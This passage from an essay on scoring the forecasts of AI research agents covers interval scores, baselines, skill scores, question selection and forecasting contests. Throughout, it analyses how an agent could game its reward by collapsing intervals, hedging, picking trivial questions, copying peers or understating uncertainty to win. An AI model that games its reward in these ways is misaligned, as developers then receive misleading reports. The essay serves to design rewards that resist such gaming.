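With a penalty of 5 per SD of width, an agent whose belief is normal with standard deviation σ expects to score 2Φ(h/σ) − 1 − 10h if it reports its mean plus or minus h. Widening the interval raises the expected score until the added probability no longer exceeds the added penalty, which happens where φ(h/σ) = 5σ. For σ = 0.05, the solution is h = 0.048, so the agent reports an interval with only a 67% chance of containing the later value. For σ = 0.10, there is no solution because φ never exceeds 0.399. Any width then lowers the expected score, so the best report is a single point.

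| Standard deviation of belief (SD) | Honest 90% interval | Best report under the charge | Chance that the best report contains y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | ± 0.030 | ± 0.031 | 92% |
| 0.03 | ± 0.049 | ± 0.042 | 84% |
| 0.05 | ± 0.082 | ± 0.048 | 67% |
| 0.07 | ± 0.115 | ± 0.036 | 39% |
| 0.10 | ± 0.164 | ± 0 | 0% |

The last row has the same uncertainty as the tutoring study of 400 pupils. An honest interval for that study is 0.33 SD wide and would lose 1.64 points for its width, while a hit earns only 1. The agent would score better by stating a single number with no uncertainty, so the district would see the most precise-looking reports for the least informative studies. Lowering the width penalty would fix this row but lead agents with good data to widen their intervals.

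This problem is a known paradox in statistics, which Gneiting and Raftery credit to J. O. Berger. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993) studied it in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* for the mean of a normal population with an unknown standard deviation. Under a loss that combines length and coverage linearly, as the reward above does, the textbook interval performs worse than one that shrinks to the sample mean when uncertainty is highest. They attributed the paradox to the loss function and showed that a suitable nonlinear penalty for length can avoid it.

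Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, found a simpler repair: divide the interval's length by the population's standard deviation before applying the penalty. The best interval is then the textbook one. For the agent, the equivalent penalty would be 0.103 per σ of width, which makes the honest 90% interval the best report whatever σ is. But the grader doesn't know σ, and if the agent supplies it, the agent can overstate it and widen the interval with almost no penalty.

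Kabaila does not recommend his own repair outside this example. He considers length and coverage too different to combine in one linear criterion, and would rather minimize length subject to a minimum coverage that holds whatever the true parameters are. That minimum would rule out intervals that collapse in the noisy cases. It suits a statistician who designs a method and can calculate its coverage, but a grader sees only one later value per study and can't tell from it how likely the interval was to contain that value.

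### Winkler's interval score

The rule that works replaces the fixed prize for a hit with a charge that depends on how far the interval missed. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. For an interval from l to u that should contain the later value with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) · max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) · max(y − u, 0).

The first term is the width. The second applies when the later value falls below the interval, and the third when it falls above. For a 90% interval, α is 0.10, so each SD of distance outside the interval carries the same penalty as 20 SD of width.

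The factor 2/α determines which quantiles of the agent's belief are the best ends for the interval. Suppose the factor is 20 and the agent raises the upper end u by a tiny amount d. The width penalty always grows by d, but if the later value lies above u, the penalty for missing it shrinks by 20d. Raising u therefore improves the expected score as long as the agent gives more than a 5% probability to values above u. The agent should stop when exactly 5% of its belief lies above the interval. By the same argument, 5% should lie below the lower end, which leaves 90% inside. With a factor of 10, the agent would stop at 10% on each side and report an 80% interval.

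The argument doesn't assume a bell curve or depend on how noisy the study is, so greater uncertainty always leads to a wider interval if the belief keeps its shape. It also rules out Bob's trick, because the expected penalty for choosing at random between several intervals is the average of their expected penalties, which can't be lower than the expected penalty for the best one. Two meteorologists who used an equivalent score in a forecasting contest in 1995 said they saw no obvious way to game it.

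For a normal belief, write k for the half-width of the interval in units of σ. The expected penalty is then

σ · [2k + (4/α) · (φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k)))].

With σ = 0.05 and α = 0.10, this gives:

| Reported width | Interval around the mean | Chance of containing y | Width (SD) | Expected charge for misses | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| single point | ± 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| half | ± 0.041 | 59% | 0.082 | 0.231 | 0.313 |
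| honest | ± 0.082 | 90% | 0.164 | 0.042 | 0.206 |
| double | ± 0.164 | 99.9% | 0.329 | under 0.001 | 0.329 |
| four times | ± 0.329 | almost 100% | 0.658 | almost 0 | 0.658 |

An agent that doubles its interval avoids nearly all misses, but the extra width adds 0.164 to its penalty while the expected penalty for misses falls by only about 0.042. An agent that always reported −1 to 1 SD would receive a penalty of 2, nearly ten times the expected penalty for an honest interval. Halving the honest interval raises the expected penalty by 52% and doubling it raises the penalty by 60%, so at this level the score penalizes the two errors about equally.

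Small departures raise the expected penalty much less. Widening the interval by a quarter adds only 7%, and narrowing it by a quarter adds 11%. A single study will usually reveal little about an agent's habits, so a developer needs many studies to detect mild inflation. Some widening is also legitimate, because the interval has to allow for sampling error in later data from a small replication.

The interval score also ranks intervals sensibly in practice. In Gneiting and Raftery's simulation, the interval that collapsed in the hardest cases was narrower on average than the natural one but had a higher average penalty, 10.64 compared with 9.55. A third interval also covered 95% but used the same range regardless of the current state of the process, and its penalty was 16.09. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) reports an extreme case of excess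 width, in which a worst-case bound covered the truth every time but scored above 10, while the best method with valid coverage scored 0.276.

The same score rewards widening intervals that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), language models' nominal 99% intervals covered only about 65% of the answers, and correcting them cut the average penalty by 54%.

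Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure, whose spreads were usually too small, and multiplied every spread by the same factor. Coverage necessarily rose with the factor, while the interval score for 90% intervals was best at 1.72 and then worsened. But coverage reached 90% only at a factor of 2.11, so the best-scoring intervals contained fewer than 90% of outcomes.

This is consistent with the argument about quantiles, which assumes that the forecaster can adjust each interval separately. A common factor can't correct the forecasts whose spreads were most misleading, and it widens the others too. An agent that learns a single correction from its average score may likewise leave its intervals slightly too narrow.

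### Which intervals can a score ask for?

An agent's belief about an effect size has many 90% intervals. The agent could leave out 5% of the probability at each end, or 2% at one end and 8% at the other. The interval score rewards the equal-tailed interval, which leaves out 5% on each side, but a reader might prefer the shortest one. The two are the same if the belief follows a bell curve and can differ if it is lopsided.

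Suppose the agent is sure that tutoring does no harm and thinks small benefits are the most likely, so it describes the effect with an exponential distribution that has a mean of 0.05 SD. Its shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 0.115 SD, and its equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.003 to 0.150 SD. The expected interval score, which is a penalty, is 0.215 for the shortest interval and 0.199 for the equal-tailed one, so the agent has a reason to report the equal-tailed one. That interval excludes zero only because the format requires 5% of the belief to lie below it, so a reader should not treat the exclusion as evidence of an effect.

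Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, asked whether some other score could get an agent to report the shortest interval. They call a feature of a belief elicitable if there is a penalty whose expected value is lowest only for the correct answer. The shortest interval is not elicitable in general, but the equal-tailed interval is, because it consists of two quantiles and each quantile has such a penalty.

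An example from Frongillo and Kash, rescaled here to test scores, shows the reason. One analyst believes that the effect has a 90% chance of lying between 0 and 0.1 SD and a 10% chance of lying between 0.2 and 0.5 SD, with the probability spread evenly within each range. Her shortest 90% interval is 0 to 0.1. Another analyst spreads the 90% evenly from 0 to 0.2 and agrees about the rest, so his shortest 90% interval is 0 to 0.2. If an agent gives some weight to each analyst, however little to the second, the interval from 0 to 0.1 falls short of 90%, and the shortest interval that reaches it is 0 to 0.2.

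If a penalty always made the shortest interval the unique best report, the best report would be 0 to 0.1 for the first analyst and 0 to 0.2 for the second. Expected penalties are averages, so the difference between the two reports' expected penalties changes linearly as the agent shifts its weight from one analyst to the other. At some mixture that gives weight to both analysts, the difference must be zero and the two reports equally good. But only 0 to 0.2 is correct for every such mixture, so no such penalty can exist.

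Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to much broader classes of beliefs, including single-peaked distributions over whole numbers. The question remains open for some smooth beliefs, notably mixtures of bell curves. No score can elicit "any interval with 90% coverage" either, so the grader should explicitly ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

Rewarding coverage alone works only when the grader fixes the width. If every agent must submit an interval 0.1 SD wide and receives a reward of 1 for a hit, its best strategy is to place the interval where it is most likely to contain the later value. Brehmer and Gneiting call this the modal interval and prove that hit-or-miss scoring is essentially the only way to elicit it. Agents can't widen their intervals under this rule, but the width no longer reflects their uncertainty.

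Many scores are suitable for equal-tailed intervals, because stretching the scale on which the penalty measures distance leaves the same two quantiles as the best report. Brehmer and Gneiting show that Winkler's score is the only one that meets two natural requirements, apart from versions that multiply it by a constant or add a term that the agent can't affect. The first is that equal misses above and below the interval receive the same penalty. The second is that moving the interval and the outcome by the same amount leaves the penalty unchanged. If the score is also smooth, the second requirement can be replaced with the requirement that a change of units only rescales the penalty.

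These are reasonable defaults for effect sizes, though a district that will only pay for effects above 0.10 SD might want to penalize errors around that value more heavily. It could do this with a stretched scale without giving the agent a reason to misreport its quantiles.

When an outcome can take only a few values, an agent can sometimes widen its interval without raising its expected penalty. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a count that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. For an 80% interval, "1 to 2" and "0 to 3" both have an expected penalty of 3, even though "0 to 3" contains every possible outcome. These ties depend on the probabilities falling exactly on the required quantiles, so they matter mainly for coarse outcomes and hardly at all for effects measured on a fine scale.

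### Several intervals at once

A single interval still leaves out much of an agent's forecast. An agent that gives an 80% chance to no effect and a 20% chance to an effect of 0.25 SD has a 90% interval from 0 to 0.25 SD. An agent with those probabilities reversed has the same interval, although the district would treat the two reports very differently. The median distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the first agent and 0.25 SD for the second.

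The weighted interval score combines a median m with K intervals at different levels:

WIS = [½ · |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) · ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the interval score of the k-th interval and αₖ is the probability that it leaves outside. The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ in the charge for misses, so that one SD of distance outside any interval adds the same amount. Without it, the widest intervals would dominate, because a 98% interval has a charge of 100 per SD and a 50% interval only 4. With many evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches CRPS, and with only a median it is proportional to absolute error. It is proper because it is a sum of proper scores, but it can't distinguish two beliefs that have the same reported quantiles.

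The three reports on the tutoring programme, scored against the later value of 0.05 SD, show that even two intervals can come fairly close to CRPS. Here the weighted score uses the median and the 50% and 90% intervals:

| Report (mean, SD) | 90% interval | Interval score (90%) | Weighted interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12, 0.071 | 0.003 to 0.237 | 0.23 | 0.037 | 0.042 |
| 0.24, 0.10 | 0.076 to 0.404 | 0.84 | 0.117 | 0.136 |
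| 0.24, 0.02 | 0.207 to 0.273 | 3.21 | 0.175 | 0.179 |

False precision nearly quadruples the penalty under the 90% interval score, but raises the weighted score by only half. A developer worried about overconfident agents could therefore give more weight to the outer intervals. The score stays proper for any nonnegative weights, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out.

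That article explains why the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, adopted this format. Earlier influenza contests used the log score and asked for a probability for each of a fixed set of ranges, but in a new epidemic nobody could say in advance which ranges would be useful. The Hub instead asked each team for a median and eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%, making 23 quantiles in total. A log score can't be calculated from these without assumptions about the tails. With more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated team would see about one outcome a week fall in those tails, outside its 98% interval.

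On forecasts from the 2016/2017 influenza season, the weighted interval score ranked 26 models almost exactly as CRPS did. It agreed less well with the log score, partly because two models had accurate central forecasts but put far too little probability in their tails. The article also splits the score into parts for width, overprediction and underprediction. This split would help in assessing research agents, because an agent that consistently overestimates effects would get most of its penalties from overprediction, where later values fall below its intervals.

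Two of the influenza models had intervals of similar width, but one had a better average score, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, because its forecasts were closer to the outcomes. Its 80% intervals contained 100% of the outcomes, so they were clearly too wide. The other model's contained 88%, which is closer to the intended 80%. A developer who wants to know whether an agent inflates its intervals therefore has to check coverage over many studies as well as the score, and keep that check out of the reward, where the agent could game it.

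## Does an accurate near-zero estimate earn full credit?

Under the scores described so far it does, as long as the estimate is equally precise. Suppose a district runs two trials with 1,600 pupils each, so that each has a standard error of 0.05 SD. An agent that relies on the data alone reports 0.02 SD for tutoring and 0.42 SD for an intensive reading course, both with an SD of 0.05. Large later studies find 0.03 and 0.43. The log score of either report is

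−ln 0.05 − ½ ln(2π) − 0.01² / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.00 − 0.92 − 0.02 = 2.06.

For a normal report, the log score depends only on the stated SD and the distance between the reported mean and the later value, not on the size of the effect. Both reports missed by 0.01. CRPS and the interval score work the same way, so both reports also have a CRPS of 0.012 SD and a 90% interval score of 0.16. A significance-based reward would give credit only for the reading course, because the tutoring estimate has a p-value of 0.69.

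The score also depends on precision. With only 100 pupils, the tutoring trial would have a standard error of 0.20 SD, and a report of 0.02 SD with that uncertainty would score 0.69 against the same later value. Neither tutoring report is statistically significant, but the chance of an effect above 0.10 SD, the smallest the district would pay for, is 5% under the precise report and 34% under the imprecise one.

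The agent with 100 pupils can't close the gap by claiming an SD of 0.05, because such overconfidence lowers its expected log score.

### Dividing by the size of the effect

A developer who adjusts the score can easily end up giving unequal credit for equally accurate estimates. For example, the developer might use relative error, the miss divided by the later value, to compare small and large effects fairly. The same miss of 0.01 SD would then count as a 33% error for the tutoring report and a 2% error for the reading report.

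Scoring by relative error also distorts what the agent reports. An agent whose estimate is 0.02 with an SD of 0.05 thinks there is a 42% chance that the later value will be below 0.01, in which case a report of 0.02 is off by more than 100%. A report of zero is always off by exactly 100%. For any normal belief, every report except zero has infinite expected relative error, because the later value might land arbitrarily close to zero. This possibility is too remote to matter for the reading course, but for small effects it means that the agent should always report zero to minimize its expected error, whatever its data show.

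A developer might want the opposite, a score that gives large effects more weight because they matter more to schools. If the penalty is squared error multiplied by the size of the later effect, an agent that expects an effect of 0.05 with an SD of 0.10 minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 0.093, because errors on outcomes near zero add little to the penalty. *Properization* (2018) gives the general rule: multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

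Checking only the large effects is an extreme case of such a weight. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) describes a weather agency that compares two rainfall forecasts by squared error, but only when rain is heavy. The second system sees the first one's forecast before issuing its own. If the agency assesses an hour only when it observes 20 mm of rain, the second system should forecast 19.9 mm even when it expects much less. Suppose the district in the tutoring example scores an agent only when the later study finds an effect of at least 0.20 SD. The agent that believes the effect is 0.05 should then report 0.24, about what a significance-based reward would have selected.

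### Subtracting a baseline

A raw log score of 2.06 is hard to interpret by itself. A common solution is to subtract the score of a baseline forecast, so that a positive number means the agent did better than the baseline. This doesn't change the best report on any question, because the baseline's score depends on the later value but not on the agent's report. Gneiting and Raftery note that adding such a term to a proper score keeps it proper.

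The subtraction can still undo equal credit. Suppose the baseline is "no effect, give or take 0.10 SD". It scores 1.34 when the later value is 0.03, and −7.86 when the later value is 0.43. The tutoring report therefore gains 0.7 over the baseline and the reading report 9.9. How lopsided the gains are depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Gain for tutoring (later value 0.03) | Gain for reading (later value 0.43) |
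|---|---|---|
| none (raw log score) | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| flat between −1 and 1 SD | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| centred on zero, SD 0.50 | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| centred on zero, SD 0.10 | 0.72 | 9.92 |

The last row is defensible. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) shows that, for proper scores on questions with a fixed set of answers, the expected gain over an earlier forecast is the value of the information that changed it. If the district really expected effects within about 0.10 SD of zero, learning that the reading course adds 0.42 SD is much more informative than learning that tutoring adds 0.02 SD. If the baseline also correctly describes how effects vary across programmes, gains as large as 9.9 will be extremely rare, and an honest agent with an SD of 0.05 would gain an average of 0.69 over all programmes.

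That average assumes that the agent doesn't choose its questions. An agent that can choose will favour programmes that probably have large effects. It expects to gain 9.1 from the reading course and 0.34 from tutoring, so one question like the first earns as much as 27 like the second. The agent therefore has a reason to prefer striking results again when it decides what to study, although it has no incentive to exaggerate any single estimate.

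A flat baseline avoids this, but it is undemanding. Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses one for its baseline score and calls it "pretty easy to beat". According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the median baseline score on continuous questions was +14 in November 2023. The median for its peer score, which compares forecasters with one another, was +3.

### Dividing by the baseline's score

Many fields go a step further and report the percentage by which a forecast improves on the baseline. Atmospheric scientists call this a skill score:

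skill = (forecaster's average score − baseline's average score) / (perfect score − baseline's average score).

The skill score equals 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the baseline. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores of this form are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, lists percentage improvement in the Brier score among the rules that are improper but still commonly used.

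The trouble comes from the skill score's denominator, which depends on the outcome. With squared error and a baseline of zero, the skill score for an estimate x and outcome y on a single question is 1 − (x − y)²/y², or one minus the square of the relative error. Consider an agent that thinks effects of 0.05 and 0.25 SD are equally likely. Under squared error, it should report the mean, 0.15. Under the skill score, an error when the effect is 0.05 counts 25 times as much as an error of the same size when the effect is 0.25, so the best report is 0.058.

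Pooling many questions before dividing greatly reduces the distortion, because a single outcome then barely changes the denominator. With 20 independent questions like this one, the best report is about 0.145. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Murphy proved in 1973 that the gain from such hedging becomes negligible for the Brier skill score as the number of independent forecasts grows. They also reject a 2004 claim that this skill score is proper as it stands. A developer who wants a percentage for a summary table can safely compute one from hundreds of studies. For the reward itself, it is safer to use subtraction or to divide by a number fixed before the later data arrive.

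### Choosing questions with obvious answers

Raw scores have the opposite bias when the agent picks its own questions. Almost anyone would predict that the colour of the answer sheet has no effect on maths scores, with an SD of perhaps 0.01. An honest report of that belief has an expected log score of 3.19, compared with 1.58 for either of the district's trials. An agent that maximizes its average score would therefore choose only questions like the one about answer sheets.

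Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove the equivalent result for yes-or-no questions. A forecaster with an average Brier penalty of p(1 − p), where p is below one half, should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if she knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, she should answer only when the chance is below 10% or above 90%. Some forecasts worsen her average whatever the outcome. If her average is 0.04 and she forecasts 30%, her penalty will be at least 0.09. The same is true of the agent and its answer sheets. A report with an SD of 0.05 can't score more than 2.08, so the tutoring question would pull down the agent's average of 3.19 even if the report were exactly right.

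Adding up raw log scores instead of averaging them doesn't help, because a skipped question then counts as zero, and the log score's zero point is arbitrary and shifts with the units. Answering the tutoring question adds an expected 1.58 to the total if effects are in SDs, but subtracts an expected 3.03 if they are in test points, at 100 points to the SD, in which case the agent should skip it.

Subtracting the baseline's score from each answer's score before adding them up makes zero meaningful, because the unit cancels out and skipping a question is equivalent to submitting the baseline. No report has a higher expected score than the agent's own belief, so an honest answer never has a negative expected gain over any baseline, and the agent has no reason to skip. But an agent with limited time will start with the questions that have the largest expected gains, and the choice of baseline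 determines which those are. The last column uses a different baseline for each question, based on what people already expect: almost certainly no effect for answer sheets, 0.20 SD for tutoring and 0.40 SD for the reading course, with a standard deviation of 0.10 around each of the last two.

| Question (agent's mean, SD) | Expected raw log score | Expected gain over "no effect, SD 0.10" | Expected gain over the question's own baseline |
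|---|---|---|---|
| answer sheets (0, 0.01) | 3.19 | 1.81 | 0 |
| tutoring (0.02, 0.05) | 1.58 | 0.34 | 1.94 |
| reading course (0.42, 0.05) | 1.58 | 9.14 | 0.34 |

Raw scores favour the trivial question, and a common baseline of zero favours the large effect. The tutoring result scores highest of the three only with question-specific baselines, because it contradicts what people believed. Under this scheme, an accurate near-zero estimate earns the most when others expected an effect, which is also when a district benefits most from knowing it.

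### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to assign the questions and require every agent to answer all of them, so that none can gain by avoiding the hard ones. Gneiting and Raftery regard scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of forecasts. Raw scores are then good enough, and accurate estimates of near-zero effects get equal credit. However, somebody has to choose the questions, and an agent gets no credit for identifying a question worth asking. If nearly all the assigned programmes have no effect, an agent that always reports "about zero" will also look competent.

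Question-specific baselines let agents choose their questions, but a person or another system must write each baseline before the later data arrive. The obvious source is the average of published effects, which will often be too high because of selection for significance. An agent could then score a gain on every question by shrinking the published average. Correcting a biased literature is useful, but after the first few questions it reveals little about the particular programme. The developer would have to update the baselines as the bias becomes known.

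The developer can also weight questions by importance, for instance by how much money depends on the answer, and give the answer-sheet question a weight of zero. The score stays proper because the weights don't depend on the outcomes. Metaculus similarly adjusts weights when several questions in a tournament are highly correlated. With this method, the developer has to judge the importance of every question in advance.

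Other agents' reports can serve as a baseline that requires no extra work. Metaculus uses such a baseline in its peer score, the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. This compensates for difficulty, since a hard question lowers everybody's score. But Sempere and Lawsen find problems with scores of this kind too. When the platform averages them, forecasters benefit from skipping questions on which the crowd is already nearly right. Someone who knows that an event is impossible gains almost nothing over a crowd that gives it a 5% chance, so answering lowers a good average.

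Summing the relative scores removes that problem but rewards copying. Suppose two agents report 0 and 0.20 SD for tutoring, and a third submits their average, 0.10, without looking at the data. Under squared error, the third agent's penalty is 0.01 lower than the average of the other two penalties, whatever the later study finds. An agent scored against a single fixed baseline gains exactly zero by copying it. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 of the site's points ranking within months by copying the community median.

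Metaculus has since changed its scoring. Its tournaments now add up peer scores and count a skipped question as zero. On many questions, it also hides the community forecast at first so nobody can copy it. Outside tournaments, it averages peer scores for one leaderboard and sums baseline scores for another, which gives credit to both careful specialists and people who answer many questions.

Peer comparison seems riskier for AI agents than for people. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster can raise her relative score by making bad forecasts from puppet accounts, and copies of an AI agent are easy to make. Relative scores also discourage sharing information, because a colleague's improvement lowers one's own score. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nearly every way of keeping score is distorting, easy to game or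 hard to interpret. That is a bit too pessimistic for a developer who controls which questions the agents receive, which public forecasting sites mostly can't do.

### Do language models ask about null effects?

An agent can earn credit for a near-zero estimate only if it takes on a question whose answer is near zero. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which hypotheses language models propose on their own. They took 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, removed the authors' hypotheses, and gave 26 models the remaining background and puzzle. A classifier then identified null hypotheses, defined as explicit claims of no effect, no relationship or no difference.

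Scientists rarely proposed null hypotheses, and all 26 models proposed them even less often, including two "deep research" agents built for long investigations. Bao and colleagues attribute the models' lower rate to their training data, which contains few null results because journals rarely publish them. The models all predate 2026, and newer ones may differ.

The same team examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. About three quarters of the abstracts contained no null claim. This share had been falling, but it rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Bao and colleagues attribute the reversal to language models, although timing alone can't rule out other causes.

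These findings describe the models' habits when nothing rewarded them for proposing a null. Still, they make a common baseline of zero look like a poor choice for agents that set their own questions, because it would reward them for going further in a direction they already favour. The findings are less worrying when the developer assigns the questions. An agent asked to estimate the effect of tutoring doesn't need to think of "no effect" as a hypothesis, only to put the right amount of probability near zero.

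### Paying for the work behind an estimate

A proper score compares a belief with an outcome, regardless of how the agent formed the belief. Suppose the agent knows that effects of school programmes scatter around zero with an SD of 0.10. If it reports that distribution without opening the data file, its expected log score is 0.88. If it analyses the trial of 400 pupils and combines the result with this prior knowledge, its SD falls to 0.071 and its expected score rises to 1.23. The agent can therefore expect nearly three quarters of the higher score without analysing the trial.

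Subtracting the "no effect, SD 0.10" baseline removes the reward an agent can get without analysing the data. The idle agent's expected reward falls to zero and the diligent agent's to 0.35. The difference is unchanged, so the subtraction alone doesn't strengthen the incentive to do the analysis. But the developer can then multiply the reward by about 3.5 without raising the average above its original level. Analysing the data would then add about 3.5 times as much reward as before.

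The choice of scoring rule also matters. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg compare proper scoring rules for yes-or-no questions by how much information they lead a forecaster to gather. In their model, the forecaster must predict whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and today she can flip it as often as she likes at a cost of c per flip. For a fair comparison, they rescale each rule so that a forecaster who knows nothing expects to score 0 and one who knows the coin's exact bias expects to score 1 on average.

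Let R(p) be the expected reward of an honest forecaster who believes the probability is p. This is the bowl-shaped curve that every strictly proper score has, and its second derivative R″ measures how sharply it bends. After n flips, one more flip raises the expected reward by about

p(1 − p) · R″(p) / (2n²).

She stops when the expected gain from another flip falls below c, which happens after about √(p(1 − p)R″(p)/(2c)) flips. If the curve bends more sharply at p, she flips coins with that bias more times. Because of the rescaling, no rule can bend sharply everywhere, so a developer has to choose where effort matters most.

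Neyman and colleagues derive the best scoring rule for each way of measuring error. For average absolute or squared error, a very harsh rule is nearly optimal. It gives a score of −√((1 − x)/x) when the forecaster assigned probability x to the actual outcome. The log score is nearly optimal for the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, and Brier's rule is nearly optimal for about the sixteenth power. In general, the more a developer cares about typical errors rather than rare large ones, the more harshly the score should penalize wrong forecasts near 0% or 100%. The theorem holds in the limit as the cost per flip approaches zero, but simulations gave similar results at realistic costs.

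More effort isn't always desirable. In *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, Noarov (2020) mentions work by Tsakas on a pollster who wants people's existing opinions and so looks for scores that discourage them from doing research first.

The coin model also implies that the forecaster's typical error shrinks only with the fourth root of c, so halving it requires a reward 16 times as large. For effect sizes, the increase needed is smaller if the later study is very large. An agent that pays for each pupil and relies on the data alone has an SD of 2/√n after n pupils. Its expected log score is therefore ½ ln n − 2.11, and one more pupil adds 1/(2n). This gain declines much more slowly than the 1/n² of the coin model, so a reward four times as large is enough to halve the error. Under CRPS, the reward has to be eight times as large.

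The coin is harder because a single flip tomorrow gives so little evidence of its bias that a careful forecast barely outscores a rough one. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to spend some of the money meant for larger rewards on larger replications.

An agent with a finished dataset can't add more pupils, but it can check for coding errors, read earlier studies or adjust for last year's test scores. That adjustment clearly improves the expected log score, but in the trial of 400 pupils it would raise the chance of a significance-based reward only from 8% to 11%.

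## Can an agent still gain by hedging?

Hedging means reporting something other than one's belief to earn a higher reward. Under a strictly proper score, it can't raise the expected reward. In practice, honest reports often look like hedges because they are closer to zero than the raw estimates from the data. Developers also often don't use the raw score as the reward. They award prizes, set pass marks, cap penalties or add bonuses, any of which can give agents a reason to hedge again.

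### Shrinking an estimate is not hedging

The agent in the earlier example combined the trial's estimate of 0.24 SD with the record of past programmes, whose effects scatter around zero, and reported 0.12 with an SD of 0.071. The trial and the past record each have an SD of 0.10, so the agent should weight them equally and believe the midpoint. An agent that reports this is stating its belief. It would submit the same distribution under the log score, CRPS or any other strictly proper score, whereas a hedger changes its report when the scoring rule changes.

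If the past record is a fair guide, shrinking the estimate also raises the expected score. Over many such programmes, an agent that shrinks has an expected log score of 1.23. An agent that always reports the raw estimate and its standard error has an expected score of 0.88, no better than the idle agent that never opens the data file.

Shrinking can hide a real discovery, since a programme that truly adds 0.30 SD will on average be reported as adding 0.15. But the stated distribution still shows the chance of a large effect, which a district will miss if it reads only the "0.12". Before the trial, the agent gave a 16% chance to an effect above 0.10 SD, the smallest the district would pay for, and a 2% chance to one above 0.20. After the trial, its report implies chances of 61% and 13%.

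The objection is stronger against the bell-shaped prior, which halves every estimate, so even 0.60 becomes 0.30. Suppose the agent instead thinks that one programme in twenty belongs to a group whose effects have an SD of 0.50. It then shrinks an estimate of 0.24 to 0.13, but one of 0.60 only to 0.57. An agent that shrinks large estimates heavily has probably underestimated how often large effects occur, and a proper score will penalize it when they do.

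### A belief in two parts

Some beliefs are harder to summarize. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that tutoring does nothing, because schools may never hold the sessions, and a 30% chance that it adds 0.4 SD. The mean is again 0.12, a value the agent considers impossible.

| Format | Report | Chance of an effect above 0.10 SD | Expected CRPS (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean only | 0.12 | not stated | 0.168 |
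| median only | 0 | not stated | 0.120 |
| 90% interval | 0 to 0.40 | not stated | – |
| bell curve | 0.12, SD 0.18 | 54% | 0.107 |
| full distribution | 70% at 0, 30% at 0.40 | 30% | 0.084 |

The interval shows that a large effect is possible but doesn't show the gap in the middle. An agent that considered every value from 0 to 0.40 equally likely would report almost the same interval, 0.02 to 0.38. Adding an 80% or a 50% interval doesn't help, because for the two-part belief these also run from 0 to 0.40. The 23 quantiles used by the COVID-19 Forecast Hub would show the gap, because those up to 65% would be 0 and those from 75% up would be 0.40.

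The bell curve could mislead the district most, because it makes an effect worth paying for look more likely than not. The agent isn't hedging when it submits this curve, because if the format allows only bell curves, this one is its best report under the log score, and its best report under CRPS is almost the same. A better format would have the agent report the probability of no effect and, separately, a distribution of the effect if there is one.

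### Prizes for the top scorer

A contest rewards entrants for beating each other, and the report most likely to win can differ from the one with the best expected score. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses even though her forecast is the best. She could win half the time by saying 0% or 100% instead.

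*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and their rank. Such forecasters typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, which makes even well-calibrated ones look overconfident.

Competition can also distort point estimates, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) show in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. In a version of their example adapted to the tutoring programme, three agents each believe the effect is 0.12, with an SD of 0.071, and the one whose report is closest to the later value wins. If all three report 0.12 and ties are broken at random, each wins a third of the time. If one reports 0.13 while the others report 0.12, it wins whenever the later value is above 0.125, which has a 47% chance.

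Contests also reward agents for understating their uncertainty. Suppose ten agents share this belief and the highest log score wins. If one of them trims its stated SD by 10%, its curve is slightly higher than the others wherever the later value falls within about one SD of the mean. Its chance of winning on a single programme rises from 10% to 66%. If the contest adds up scores over 100 programmes, its chance is still 24%.

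People do play contests this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. A developer who tests ten versions of an agent and keeps the best scorer is running a similar contest. This selection favours slightly overconfident versions, even if none of them adjusts its estimates to win.

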